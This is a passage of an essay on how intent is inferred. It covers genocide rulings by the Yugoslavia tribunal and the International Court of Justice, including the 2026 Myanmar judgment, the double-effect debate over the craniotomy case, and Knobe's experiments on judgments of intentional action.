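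- other crimes systematically directed against the same group, even if other people committed them
- the scale and general nature of the atrocities in the region or country
- the deliberate choice of victims for their membership of the group, while sparing outsiders

In *Jelisić* (2001), the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal added the repetition of destructive and discriminatory acts to the facts from which a court may infer genocidal intent. Goran Jelisić had murdered detainees at a camp in the Bosnian town of Brčko and called himself the "Serb Adolf". The trial judges acquitted him of genocide because he seemed to kill at random and had released at least one prisoner. The appeal judges thought that a reasonable court could have treated such mercy as an aberration, but they did not order a new trial. They also held that a personal motive, such as money or power, does not rule out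 an intent to destroy the group.

The tribunal's most important case on collective intent was *Krstić*. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, separated the men from the women, and killed between 7,000 and 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Soldiers later dug up the mass graves and reburied the bodies elsewhere to hide them. The forces bused the women, young children and old people away, and General Radislav Krstić's lawyers argued that an army that wanted to destroy the community would not have spared this group. The appeal judges replied in 2004 that the army may have spared them because of international attention. They added that killing the men and removing everyone else would still end the community at Srebrenica, as the army must have known.

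The judges were sure that some members of the army's main staff intended genocide, and they did not need to identify each of them. They were not sure that Krstić himself shared that intent, but he knew of it and let his troops and equipment be used to carry it out, so they convicted him only of aiding and abetting genocide.

An intent inferred from a pattern of conduct belongs to whoever directed the pattern, and not necessarily to everyone who took part. This assumes that somebody directed it. A large group, whether of soldiers or AI agents, can produce a regular pattern even if its members act for different reasons, such as revenge, loot or fear of their commanders. At Srebrenica, the buses, the separation of the men and the reburials were hard to explain without central organisation. The number of deaths alone would have been weaker evidence of it.

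### The only reasonable inference

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides disputes between states and cannot try individuals. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), it required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide. A claimant state could prove intent to destroy the group by showing a general plan. If it relied on a pattern of conduct instead, the pattern had to be one that could only point to that intent. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the court explained that this meant the intent had to be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" from the acts.

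The ICJ found that the Srebrenica massacre met the test. It largely adopted the Yugoslavia tribunal's findings and dated the intent to about 12 or 13 July 1995, after the town had fallen. As Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) recounts, the court did not attribute the massacre to Serbia. It held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and to help punish it.

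Elsewhere in Bosnia, the court found massive killings and terrible abuse, including in the camps around Prijedor, but no proof of an intent to destroy the group. Bosnia argued that the same acts, repeated in so many places, revealed a single intent. It also relied on the Bosnian Serb leaders' declared aim in 1992 of separating their people from the other communities. The court answered that the leaders could achieve that aim by expelling the others, without destroying them.

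Both sides' claims in the Croatian case also failed because the court saw an aim to expel rather than to destroy. The court compared the number of Croats killed with the size of the group to see whether Serb forces had used their opportunities to destroy it. It considered the number small, even using Croatia's figure of 12,500 deaths. Serbia's counter-claim concerned a Croatian offensive in 1995 that drove out most of the Serbs in the Krajina region. Minutes of a meeting held before the offensive suggested that Croatia's leaders expected and wanted the Serbs to leave, but the court held that this did not amount to an intent to destroy them.

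### Objections to the test

Critics say the test makes genocide nearly impossible to prove, because another purpose is almost always plausible. Mass killings by armies usually happen during wars, so governments can say that their armies were fighting rebels, taking territory or punishing an enemy. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued before the Myanmar judgment that the court's rules of evidence were designed to make findings of genocide rare. In *Genocide in Myanmar*, a report on the January 2026 hearings, the international lawyer Melanie O'Brien objects that the Convention's text does not support the test and that people who commit genocide can also have other intents.

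Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom made a more moderate argument when they intervened jointly in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* in 2023. They accepted that genocide is exceptionally grave but asked the court not to set the threshold so high that genocide would be almost impossible to find. They argued that judges should consider the evidence as a whole and reject alternative explanations that are merely conceivable. The Free Press Journal's *The International Court Of Justice's Verdict On The Rohingya Genocide* reports that Britain and other European countries also asked the court to consider the treatment of children, gender-based violence and displacement.

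The usual reply is that a charge this serious requires near certainty. A state that loses such a case may owe reparations for generations and will bear the label of genocide for even longer. Martin writes that shortly before the Myanmar judgment, the US ambassador to the United Nations warned the court not to lower the threshold, because others could later use a weaker standard against the United States and its allies.

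This reply has more force in a criminal trial, where a mistaken conviction sends someone to prison. A state cannot be imprisoned, and a mistaken dismissal harms the survivors. The ICJ also has no lesser charge to consider. An English jury that doubts a killer's intent can convict him of manslaughter, but the Genocide Convention gives the ICJ no power to decide whether a state committed crimes against humanity instead. If the ICJ doubts the intent, it must dismiss the genocide claim, however many people died.

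### An army with two purposes

Some of the disagreement comes from misreading the test as requiring genocide to be the perpetrator's only purpose. Suppose an army burns a minority's villages and kills several thousand people, and the rest flee abroad. Judges think the army wanted to destroy the group, to expel it, or both. They then learn that soldiers repeatedly fired on boats carrying people out of the country. Assume this is 20 times as probable if the army meant to destroy the group as if it meant only to expel it.

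| What the army wanted | Before the evidence of the boats | After it |
|---|---|---|
| To destroy the group, not expel it | 15% | 24% |
| To destroy and expel it | 45% | 73% |
| To expel it, not destroy it | 40% | 3% |

Before the judges hear about the boats, the probability that the army intended destruction is 15% + 45%, or 60%. A court could find genocide if it needed only the most probable inference, but not under the ICJ's test, because expulsion alone, with a probability of 40%, is plainly a reasonable alternative.

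The new evidence raises the odds of an intent to destroy from 60:40 to 30:1, a probability of about 97%. The ICJ has never put a number on its test, but a court might now say that no other inference is reasonable. The probability that the army also wanted to expel the group is still about 76%. If the test required destruction to be the army's only purpose, the claim would fail, because the probability of that is 24%.

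Myanmar accepted this distinction. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* explains Myanmar's argument that evidence might support three inferences: that a state had only genocidal intent, both genocidal intent and another aim, or only the other aim. The claim fails if the third inference is reasonable. According to Klamberg's *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026), the judges also accepted the distinction but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Klamberg thinks courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports an alternative and whether that alternative excludes genocidal intent.

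### *The Gambia v. Myanmar*

About 815,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, lived in the north of Myanmar's Rakhine State before August 2017. On 25 August, a Rohingya armed group attacked at least 30 security posts, and the army began what it called clearance operations the same day. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, and the ICJ later accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The Gambia, which had no direct connection with these events, sued Myanmar in 2019 as a fellow party to the Genocide Convention.

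At the hearings in January 2026, Paul Reichler, a lawyer for The Gambia, accepted the court's test and argued that the evidence met it. His colleague Philippe Sands said the campaign was too large and systematic for counter-terrorism to explain, as The New York Times' *Myanmar* (2026) reported.

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, decided on 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide. The court kept both the requirement of fully conclusive evidence and the only-reasonable-inference test, but it did not insist on one uniform pattern of conduct. Its list of factors begins with the "general context", including other culpable acts systematically directed against the group, which closely follows the wording of *Akayesu*. Under that heading the court considered discriminatory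 laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement. It also considered how the army chose its victims, the burning of villages and settlement of other people on the land, the sexual violence, the attacks on children, and how systematic and extensive the conduct was.

Myanmar had denied investigators access and withheld information that only it had. The court therefore allowed itself to draw inferences more freely about those matters, as it had in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it inferred that Albania knew about mines in its own waters. Myanmar did not have to disprove genocide, so the court was still drawing inferences case by case rather than applying a presumption.

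The court then considered Myanmar's alternative explanations. It accepted that insurgents had attacked the security forces but found much of the operation inconsistent with fighting insurgents. Regan reports in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* that the army did not distinguish between militants and civilians. Reading out the judgment, the court's president said the violence "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population". The court gave particular weight to the sexual violence, the extreme violence against children and the attacks on people who were already fleeing.

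The six dissenting judges accepted that the army had committed serious violations. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment and the joint dissent, reports that they considered forced displacement and collective punishment each a reasonable explanation of its conduct. Akin notes that they also thought the majority had weakened the test by adding up contextual evidence.

Their second criticism is right about some of the evidence. Discriminatory laws, hate speech and burnt villages are about as likely if a government wants to expel a minority as if it wants to destroy it, so more evidence of this kind does little to distinguish the two aims. Attacks on people who are already leaving do more to distinguish them, because an army that only wants people gone has little reason to stop them. But an army that also wants to punish them does have a reason, so displacement and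 punishment together explain more of the evidence than either does alone. The majority's answer depends on its view that the violence was far more extreme than punishment would require, and judges can disagree about how much violence punishment would require.

Ten thousand deaths is about 1.2% of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine. At Srebrenica, the Bosnian Serb army killed nearly a fifth of a community of about 40,000. In the Croatian case, the court had treated a small proportion of deaths as evidence against genocidal intent, so the majority in the Myanmar case could not rely on the number of deaths alone and needed to rely more on how Myanmar's army behaved.

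The court also defined the destruction of a group more broadly. Aceris Law reports that, according to the court, destruction is not confined to the death or physical injury of the group's members. This makes expulsion harder to distinguish from destruction, because people whom an army has raped, driven out and prevented from returning may no longer survive as a group. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the court's approach blurs the distinction between ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity and genocide.

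In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), international lawyer Marko Milanovic concludes that the court kept its strict test for genocidal intent but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before. He finds the dissenters' complaint partly accurate as a description, but considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole.

### *South Africa v. Israel*

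South Africa sued Israel under the Convention in December 2023 over its military campaign in Gaza, and the court has not decided whether Israel committed genocide. At the first hearings, in January 2024, South Africa inferred intent from both conduct and words. Its lawyers described the scale of the killing and destruction, and a siege that cut off food, water and fuel. They also quoted statements by Israeli leaders, including Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's reference to Amalek, a people the Hebrew Bible commands the Israelites to wipe out. They argued that soldiers in Gaza had understood and repeated this reference.

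Israel replied that it was fighting Hamas after the massacre of 7 October 2023, and that many of the deaths occurred because Hamas operated among civilians. It argued that South Africa had taken statements out of context or quoted people who did not decide policy, and that the court should look instead at the decisions of the war cabinet and security cabinet. It also cited its evacuation warnings and its efforts to let in aid as evidence against an intent to destroy Palestinians. South Africa argued that the order to evacuate northern Gaza was itself destructive, because it sent over a million people to places without enough food, water or shelter.

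In its order of 26 January 2024, the court quoted some of the leaders' statements and found that at least some of the rights South Africa wanted it to protect were plausible. It ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts, but did not have to decide at that stage whether Israel had genocidal intent. Judge Georg Nolte voted for the measures even though he was not persuaded that South Africa had plausibly shown such intent behind the military operation itself.

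JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya* reports that Israel again rejected the allegations in a March 2026 written filing, saying its campaign targeted Hamas and other terrorist groups. South Africa's reply is due in November 2027 and Israel's response in May 2029.

The Myanmar judgment helps South Africa on one point, because Israel cannot defeat the claim merely by showing that it had a military aim. South Africa must still exclude the possibility that this was Israel's only aim. Milanovic points out that most of the Rohingya victims were already in the army's power when soldiers killed or abused them, whereas most deaths in Gaza came from the fighting itself. Diana Buttu, a Palestinian-Canadian lawyer interviewed in The New Arab's *What Myanmar genocide ruling at ICJ means for Israel-Gaza case*, thinks the evidence of intent is clearer against Israel because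 so many officials made incriminating statements. In *After Myanmar*, Mann (2026) thinks the judgment makes South Africa's legal case considerably stronger but may make the judges more cautious for political reasons.

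## Whether the kind of act settles what is intended: the craniotomy dispute

In the genocide cases, judges disagreed largely because they could not tell what an army's leaders wanted. Moral philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether the doctor in the craniotomy case intended a death, even though everyone can agree on what he knew and wanted.

A woman is in labour, and the baby's head is too large to pass through the birth canal. If the surgeon does nothing, both will die. He can save the mother by crushing the baby's skull, perhaps after emptying it, and removing the body. Surgeons once used this operation, called a craniotomy, in such emergencies. Afterwards the surgeon says he intended only to make the skull smaller. He knew the baby would die, but he denies intending the death.

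Most of the writers in this dispute are Catholics who regard the baby as an innocent human being whom nobody may intentionally kill. The Holy Office, the Vatican body responsible for doctrine, ruled in 1884 and again in 1889 that Catholic institutions could not safely teach that the operation was permissible. But the question about intent does not depend on the status of a fetus, and the same problem comes up with adults.

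### Double effect

The surgeon's defence relies on the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas wrote that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. In his example, a man defending himself saves his own life and kills his attacker, which can be lawful if he intends only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs.

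The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard version from 1949. Someone may do an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

- the act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one
- the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one
- there is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect

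Suppose one pilot bombs an arms factory, knowing that people who live nearby will die. Another bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. Even if the same number of people die, the doctrine can permit the first attack but forbids the second.

It also explains why almost all Catholic moralists allow a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, although the fetus will die. If the death in a craniotomy is also a side effect, the surgeon has to show only that the operation is fair to the baby and that the reason for it is serious enough. If he intends the death, traditional Catholic teaching forbids the operation, even though both patients will die without it. Secular versions of the doctrine are less strict and may require only a stronger justification for an intended harm.

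### The agent's plan

In *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001) give the fullest defence of the surgeon. All three are Catholic philosophers who consider it always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally. They argue that people deliberate by comparing proposals, each combining a purpose with a means of achieving it. On their account, someone who adopts a proposal intends its purpose and its means, and everything else he brings about is a side effect, however certain it is.

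In one of their examples, a farmer castrates his calves to make them fat and easy to manage. This also makes them sterile, which is no use to him. Another farmer might castrate his calves because he wants them sterile. Nobody watching could tell the two farmers apart, but only the second intends the sterility. A side effect can even be part of the act itself. A woman with a severe stutter testifies at her brother's trial and stutters through everything she says. She is trying to speak as well as she can and does not intend to stutter.

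Feelings don't settle what someone intends either. A spy pushes his house guest over a cliff because she has discovered his treason. He is fond of her and disgusted with himself, but he intends her death because he chose it as the way to silence her.

According to this argument, a person intends a result only if it is his end or a means he has chosen to reach it. In a craniotomy, the baby's death is neither, because what helps the mother is the smaller skull. The surgeon therefore does not intend the death.

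The second premise is hard to deny. If the baby had already died in the birth canal, the surgeon would perform the same operation. By contrast, a doctor who uses the same movements in an elective abortion would have no reason to operate if the fetus were already dead. A rough test of intent to kill is whether the person would count his act as a failure if the victim lived, and the surgeon would be delighted if the baby somehow survived.

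The first premise is more controversial because of what else it implies. Finnis and colleagues accept that a man who bombs an airliner to collect the insurance on the aircraft does not intend the passengers' deaths, though they still condemn him for being willing to cause them. English judges would say he intended the deaths, since he knew they were virtually certain, and most people would probably agree. The case is therefore a serious counterexample for anyone who wants "intentional killing" to cover the worst killings. It is less serious for Finnis and colleagues, who think causing a death as a side effect can be as wicked as intending one.

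They also leave open whether a craniotomy is unfair to the baby and therefore wrong for a different reason. They read the Holy Office's rulings as advice to be cautious, since "cannot be safely taught" does not mean "is wrong".

### Directing the intention

If intent depends on the agent's own plan, he may be tempted to describe that plan in whatever way suits him. Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician and religious writer, made this charge against Jesuit moralists in his *Provincial Letters*. In the seventh letter (1656), a Jesuit explains the method of "directing the intention". He says that a gentleman challenged to a duel may go to the appointed field if he means only to walk there while waiting for someone, and may defend himself if the other man attacks.

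The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe revived the charge in her 1961 essay "War and Murder", which Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect* quotes at length. She considered double effect essential to Christian ethics but thought people had abused it since the seventeenth century. In one of her examples, a servant holds the ladder for his criminal master and tells himself he is only trying to keep his job. Anscombe blamed this abuse on the theory, which she traced to Descartes, that an intention is an inner act a person can produce at will. On that theory, anyone can make an act lawful with "a little speech to yourself" about what he intends.

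Finnis and colleagues have a good answer to this. Their theory depends on the agent's actual reasons, which may differ from the reasons he gives other people or himself. They describe a man who is attacked by someone he has long hated and uses the chance to kill him. Any observer would think he was only defending himself, but he intends to kill. Pascal's gentleman also fails their test. Wanting a walk does not explain why he chose that field at that hour, and if the duel were cancelled he would presumably stay at home.

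Pascal's satire is therefore effective against false accounts of a plan, but the surgeon's account may be true. Finnis and colleagues say that the truth about an intention is available "primarily if not exclusively to the acting person". Anyone else has to believe the surgeon or infer his plan from what he did.

### The man at the pump

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) had already offered a way to discuss intent without looking for an inner act. In her account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window startled him can say what caused the movement, but he had no reason for making it.

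The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints her best-known example, in which a man pumps drinking water into a house. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house lead a murderous state, and the poisoner has told the man that better rulers will take over if they die. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, and he contracts certain muscles, casts a shadow on some rocks and makes the pump click in a rhythm.

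All these descriptions are true of one action, but he does not act intentionally under all of them. If someone asks why he is tapping out that rhythm, he may say he did not know he was, and then the question does not apply. Other answers link several descriptions. He is moving his arm to pump water, pumping to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people in the house. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an answer to "Why?" is often a further description of the same action. Oedipus, for example, intentionally struck a man but did not intentionally strike his father, although there was only one blow.

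A surgeon who is asked "Why are you killing the baby?" cannot reply that he did not know he was killing it, but he might say that he is only trying to get it out. Anscombe considers a similar reply from a man who knows about the poison but says that he did not care about it and was only doing his job. This answer would not make the poisoning intentional. She then asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. Her objection to this "little speech" shows that he cannot, and she thinks others can often tell what a man intends from a true description of what he is doing.

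Anscombe also gives a test for whether someone does one thing in order to bring about another. He cannot claim to act with that intention if he accepts that the first will not lead to the second. The surgeon would still crush the skull if he learned that this would not kill the baby, but he would have no reason to continue if he learned that it would not make the skull smaller. By this test, he crushes the skull to make it smaller, not to kill the baby.

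In "War and Murder", however, Anscombe says it is nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". The surgeon can agree, since he admits intending to crush the skull. The disagreement is then about whether "killing the baby" is another description of his means or describes only the result. Her account of action clarifies this question but does not answer it.

Murphy, in *The Principle of Double Effect*, uses Anscombe's distinction between acting intentionally and acting with an intention to explain the first two conditions of the doctrine. Perhaps the surgeon kills the baby intentionally, because he knowingly performs an act that is a killing, but does not act with the intention that the baby die. The operation could then meet the second condition and still fail the first, because it is the wrong kind of act. Finnis and colleagues concede that the lethal damage can be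 called "intentional" in some senses of the word, but deny that the word has any of those senses in the ban on killing the innocent. So a large part of the dispute is about what the ban covers, and learning more about the surgeon's mind would not resolve that part.

### The end of the act

Many Thomists (followers of Aquinas) think that an act has an end of its own, which is what acts of that kind are by nature directed towards. This can differ from the end of the agent, which is what he hopes to achieve. For example, the end of giving money to a beggar is to relieve his poverty, even if the giver's own end is to impress his neighbours.

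The American Thomist Steven Long, in *Regarding the Nature of the Object of the Moral Act*, argues against Finnis and colleagues that if a chosen act is by nature directed to the agent's further end, the two form a single act. If it is not so directed, the agent performs two acts and has to answer for both. Aquinas's example is a man who commits adultery in order to steal. Theft is his main purpose, but he is still an adulterer, because adultery is not by its nature a way of stealing.

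Long agrees that physical movements alone do not determine the kind of act. Pushing an old woman out of the way of a bus is plainly a different act from pushing her in front of it. But he insists that nobody may ignore the physical character of the act. Otherwise, someone could light Long's cigarette with a flamethrower and claim to intend only to light the cigarette, since the part of the flame that reaches the cigarette is not the part that burns Long.

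The flamethrower example is effective as ridicule, but Finnis and colleagues could treat it like the bomb on the airliner and say that the man does a terrible wrong without intending to burn anyone. Long needs more than the example's absurdity to show that this description of the man is false.

Long's theory also has to separate the craniotomy from ordinary surgery. Cutting open a patient's chest would be savage if done for its own sake, but Long considers it a medical act when a heart surgeon does it, because it is by nature a step towards repairing the heart. But crushing the skull is also a necessary step towards removing the baby and saving the mother. Long replies that medicine is different from defence. Someone may deliberately use lethal force against an attacker, even one who is not morally responsible, because the attacker is endangering others, but the baby is not attacking anyone.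 This is a good reason to think the operation wrongs the baby, but it does not show that the surgeon intends the baby's death.

Long also admits in a footnote that crushing a skull brings death "given the state of technology". If surgeons could rebuild a crushed skull, the same movements would injure the baby without killing it. So death follows from crushing a skull in present circumstances, but it is not part of what crushing a skull is. A defender of Long could say that people always act in particular circumstances, which help to make the act what it is, but would then need to explain which circumstances count. When an arms factory is bombed, the deaths of people living beside it can also be unavoidable in the circumstances.

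William May, another Catholic moralist, put the case against the surgeon more bluntly, writing that someone who chooses to crush an infant's skull and brain cannot avoid intending its death. Finnis and colleagues object that he asserts this without arguing for it. Rhonheimer (2011), in *Vital Conflicts, Direct Killing, and Justice*, likewise accuses his critics of presupposing a physical definition of "direct" killing that they ought to defend.

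Chappell (2013) argues in *What have I done?* that the content of an intentional action depends on people's ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing it, rather than on the natures of acts. Most people would say that someone who knowingly crushes a living baby's skull is killing the baby, so on this view the surgeon could not separate the two in his own mind. The weakness is that people describe acts for many purposes. They may say that the surgeon "killed the baby" simply because the baby died at his hands, just as they say that a careless driver killed a pedestrian.

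### How close is too close?

The English philosopher Philippa Foot described the same problem in 1967 with a story about potholers, or cave explorers. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes it at length. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave and traps his companions behind him. The water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. They blow him up and say they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces".

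Foot thought that supporters of double effect would rightly reject this excuse. Her argument assumes that it is absurd to deny that the potholers intend the man's death. If that is absurd, intending must cover more than what strictly serves the plan. She suggested that it might include anything very close to the agent's literal aim, but asked how anyone could say what is close enough. Finnis and colleagues could avoid that question by accepting that the potholers do not intend the death and condemning the explosion as unfair instead. The explosion would be easier to condemn as unfair in the version where the man's head is outside the cave and rescuers will reach him later. It would be harder in the version where he will drown with the rest.

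The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the problem worse in 1981 with the case of a pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. Bennett argued that her plan requires only that the enemy believe the civilians are dead until the war ends, and that it would not suffer if they then came back to life. If the surgeon does not intend a death, it seems that the pilot doesn't either, and the doctrine no longer prohibits even its standard example of an intentional killing.

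Bennett's argument is weaker when applied to an actual bomber, who may well plan to kill people because she knows no other way to make them seem dead. Their deaths are then her chosen means, just as the spy chose his guest's death as the way to silence her. But Bennett's imagined bomber can choose to drop the bombs, expecting this to make people seem dead, without including their deaths among her reasons.

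Supporters of the doctrine need a definition of closeness that covers the potholers and the bomber of civilians without also covering the bomber of the factory. The obvious definitions fail:

- **Certainty.** The pilot who bombs the factory may be just as sure that civilians will die.
- **Causal order.** A soldier throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends. The destruction of his body comes first and is what saves them, but supporters of the doctrine do not usually consider this suicide.
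- **Logical necessity.** It is not a contradiction to say that someone survived having his skull crushed, or even being blown to pieces. A definition this strict would miss the very cases that closeness was supposed to cover.
- **A single, indivisible performance.** Grisez argued in 1970 that a craniotomy kills the baby and saves the mother in one act. Jean Porter (1996), a theologian at Notre Dame, pointed out that if the surgeon walked away after crushing the skull, the mother would almost certainly still die. Grisez and his co-authors now call the idea a false step.

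The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear solution to the closeness problem has emerged.

### Quinn's revision

In 1989, the American philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and whether this contributes to the harm they suffer. Quinn called such conduct direct agency and held that it needs a stronger justification than other harmful conduct. The surgeon's act counts as direct agency whether or not he intends the baby's death, because he deliberately does something to the baby's skull and the baby dies of it.

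The table shows which deaths each test would probably put in the more serious category. Bennett's bomber is the one who only needs people to appear dead.

| Test | Cancerous womb | Craniotomy | Potholers | Bennett's bomber | Factory bomber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death is part of the agent's plan | No | No | No | No | No |
| The agent knows that death is practically certain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
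| The act is by nature directed to death | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent uses the victim in a way that leads to death | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Quinn's test gives the traditional answers in all five cases without appealing to the natures of acts. But Fischer and colleagues argue that the problem of closeness still arises in a different form. In their example, Jack is in a library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but he would be embarrassed if Sam heard him. He sends Sam away with a false story about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purpose, and Sam died as a result, yet nobody would compare Jack with a bomber of civilians.

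Quinn could answer that the harm must come from the very aspect of the victim's involvement that served the agent's purpose. This would excuse Jack, who only needed Sam to be out of the library, because the drive killed Sam. But it would also excuse Bennett's bomber, who only needed people to seem dead, because the bombs killed them. To tell the two cases apart, Quinn has to say how closely the useful aspect and the harm must be connected.

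Quinn could also require the agent to foresee the harm. That would exclude Jack, who had no idea that Sam would die, and still include the surgeon and the potholers. It would not help with another of their examples, in which a pilot aims at a school to terrorise the enemy, misses and hits a hospital. Her purpose does not depend on anything she planned for the people in the hospital, so Quinn's test seems to treat their deaths as less serious, although they are the kind of harm she wanted.

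Quinn's revision also puts the soldier on the grenade in the direct category, because he deliberately uses his own body as a shield. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan points out that if someone had pushed the soldier onto the grenade, people would certainly say that person intended the harm. Quinn can accept this, since he allows direct agency when the benefit is great enough. But anyone defending the soldier or lethal self-defence then needs a justification other than the claim that the death was a side effect. Quinn may have found a morally important feature of the craniotomy, but his test does not settle whether the surgeon intended the baby to die.

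### Evidence of intent and definitions of intent

The claim that the kind of act shows what the surgeon intended could be evidential, meaning that people who knowingly crush a baby's skull nearly always aim at its death. It could also be constitutive, meaning that knowingly crushing a baby's skull is one way of intending its death, whatever else the surgeon had in mind. The two are easy to confuse because both allow an observer to infer the intent from the act.

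Only the evidential claim can be rebutted by evidence about the surgeon's purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of every 100 people who perform this kind of act aim at the death, so the odds are 19 to 1. Hospital records show that the mother was dying in obstructed labour and that the surgeon used the same procedure when a baby was already dead. If these records are 50 times as probable if the surgeon aimed only at removing the baby than if the aim was the death, the odds fall to 19 to 50, or a probability of about 28%. On the constitutive claim, the probability of intent is 1 from the start, so no such evidence can lower it.

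Evidence can still show that the act did not belong to the class. For example, a surgeon who believed the baby was already dead did not knowingly crush a living baby's skull. The definition can also be wrong, but critics must show this by argument and counterexample, as Bennett and Foot do. May's claim about the craniotomy is constitutive, like Puppe's criterion for intent in German law, so a survey of what surgeons want would not refute it. Someone who starts with the evidential claim and then says that an exceptional surgeon *must* have intended the death has switched to the constitutive claim and needs a new argument for it.

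Finnis and colleagues regard outward conduct only as evidence of intent. For example, someone who is merely defending himself will usually stop when the attacker runs away, whereas someone who wants to kill may finish him off. Porter objected that people who intend to kill sometimes stop too. A doctor who gives a suffering patient an injection intending to kill him may stop when it unexpectedly relieves his pain. Finnis and colleagues reply that they offered stopping as a sign of intent, not as its definition. This is a good reply, but an observer who relies on such signs has to assume that the agent chooses sensible means to his ends.

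They also accept that a jury can reason well and still be wrong about an intent. In one of their examples, a shopkeeper who has been robbed many times announces that she will kill the next robber, but she is bluffing. When a young man moves something suspicious inside his coat, she thinks he is about to rob her at gunpoint, aims at his shoulder and hits his heart. A jury that knows about her threat and sees where the bullet went may well conclude that she meant to kill him.

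## How reliably people judge intent in a single case

The shopkeeper's jury reasoned well from misleading evidence. Case-by-case inference assumes that jurors usually reason well and that they use "intent" in its legal sense. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly by asking people to judge short written stories.

### The chairman and the environment

In the best-known experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories (*Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, 2003). In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. He adds that it will also harm the environment in one story, and that it will also help the environment in the other. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environmental effect and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme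 goes ahead, with the predicted effect.

In both stories, the chairman was equally sure of the effect on the environment and equally indifferent to it. Of the people who read that he harmed the environment, 82% said he did so intentionally, but only 23% of those who read that he helped it said he helped intentionally.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends a squad there, knowing that this will move the men into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other. This time 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, and 30% said he intentionally took them out of it. Both samples were small, but other researchers have since found the same asymmetry, now called the Knobe effect, in several cultures and in preschool children.

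The usual definitions of intent ignore whether an effect is good or bad, so they cannot make the majority right in both groups. If people intend only what they aim at, the chairman intended neither effect, so 82% of the first group and 23% of the second were wrong. If people also intend whatever they know to be virtually certain, as *Woollin* suggests, he intended both, so 18% of the first group and 77% of the second were wrong.

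Criminal trials always concern alleged harm, as in the story where the chairman harms the environment. Jurors who think like Knobe's participants will therefore tend to find intent whenever the accused knowingly caused harm. That is close to the legal test in an English murder trial, but it is a mistake where the law requires the accused to have aimed at the harm.

### Bias, or part of the concept?

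Knobe also asked people to rate, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise the chairman and the lieutenant deserved. Blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the effect intentional. He suggested that this difference might explain the asymmetry. But people may blame the chairman more because they already think he acted intentionally.

If blame does influence judgements of intent, it may distort them. The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer argued in 2006 that, if so, a person on trial for a serious crime may not get an unbiased hearing, since jurors who are appalled by what happened will find intent more easily. Alternatively, the ordinary concept of intentional action may be partly moral. In that case Knobe's participants applied their own concept correctly, and a court that wants jurors to apply a different one has to explain it to them.

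Percentages like Knobe's aren't enough to choose between these readings, because people's answers depend on more than their concepts. Edouard Machery, another philosopher, objected that Knobe had no principled way to separate the two. As Knobe acknowledged in a reply, Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted his finding about ordinary language but questioned what people's use of words shows. Someone who says that the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally may seem to be excusing him. People might therefore say "intentionally" to avoid that impression, whatever they think about his state of mind.

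*The Knobe Effect*, an overview of the debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to the concept of intentional action and those that do not. Quillien and German offer one of the first kind in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*. They propose that people call an effect intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen or not to happen. If the chairman had cared about the environment as most people do, he might have cancelled the harmful programme, so the harm depended on his attitude. But he would have approved the helpful programme either way. The help would have depended on his attitude only if he might have wanted to *prevent* it, and few readers will consider that because hardly anyone wants to. If this is right, moral norms affect the answer only by affecting which alternatives people think of, and anger at the chairman need not be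 involved.

### Four guilty states of mind

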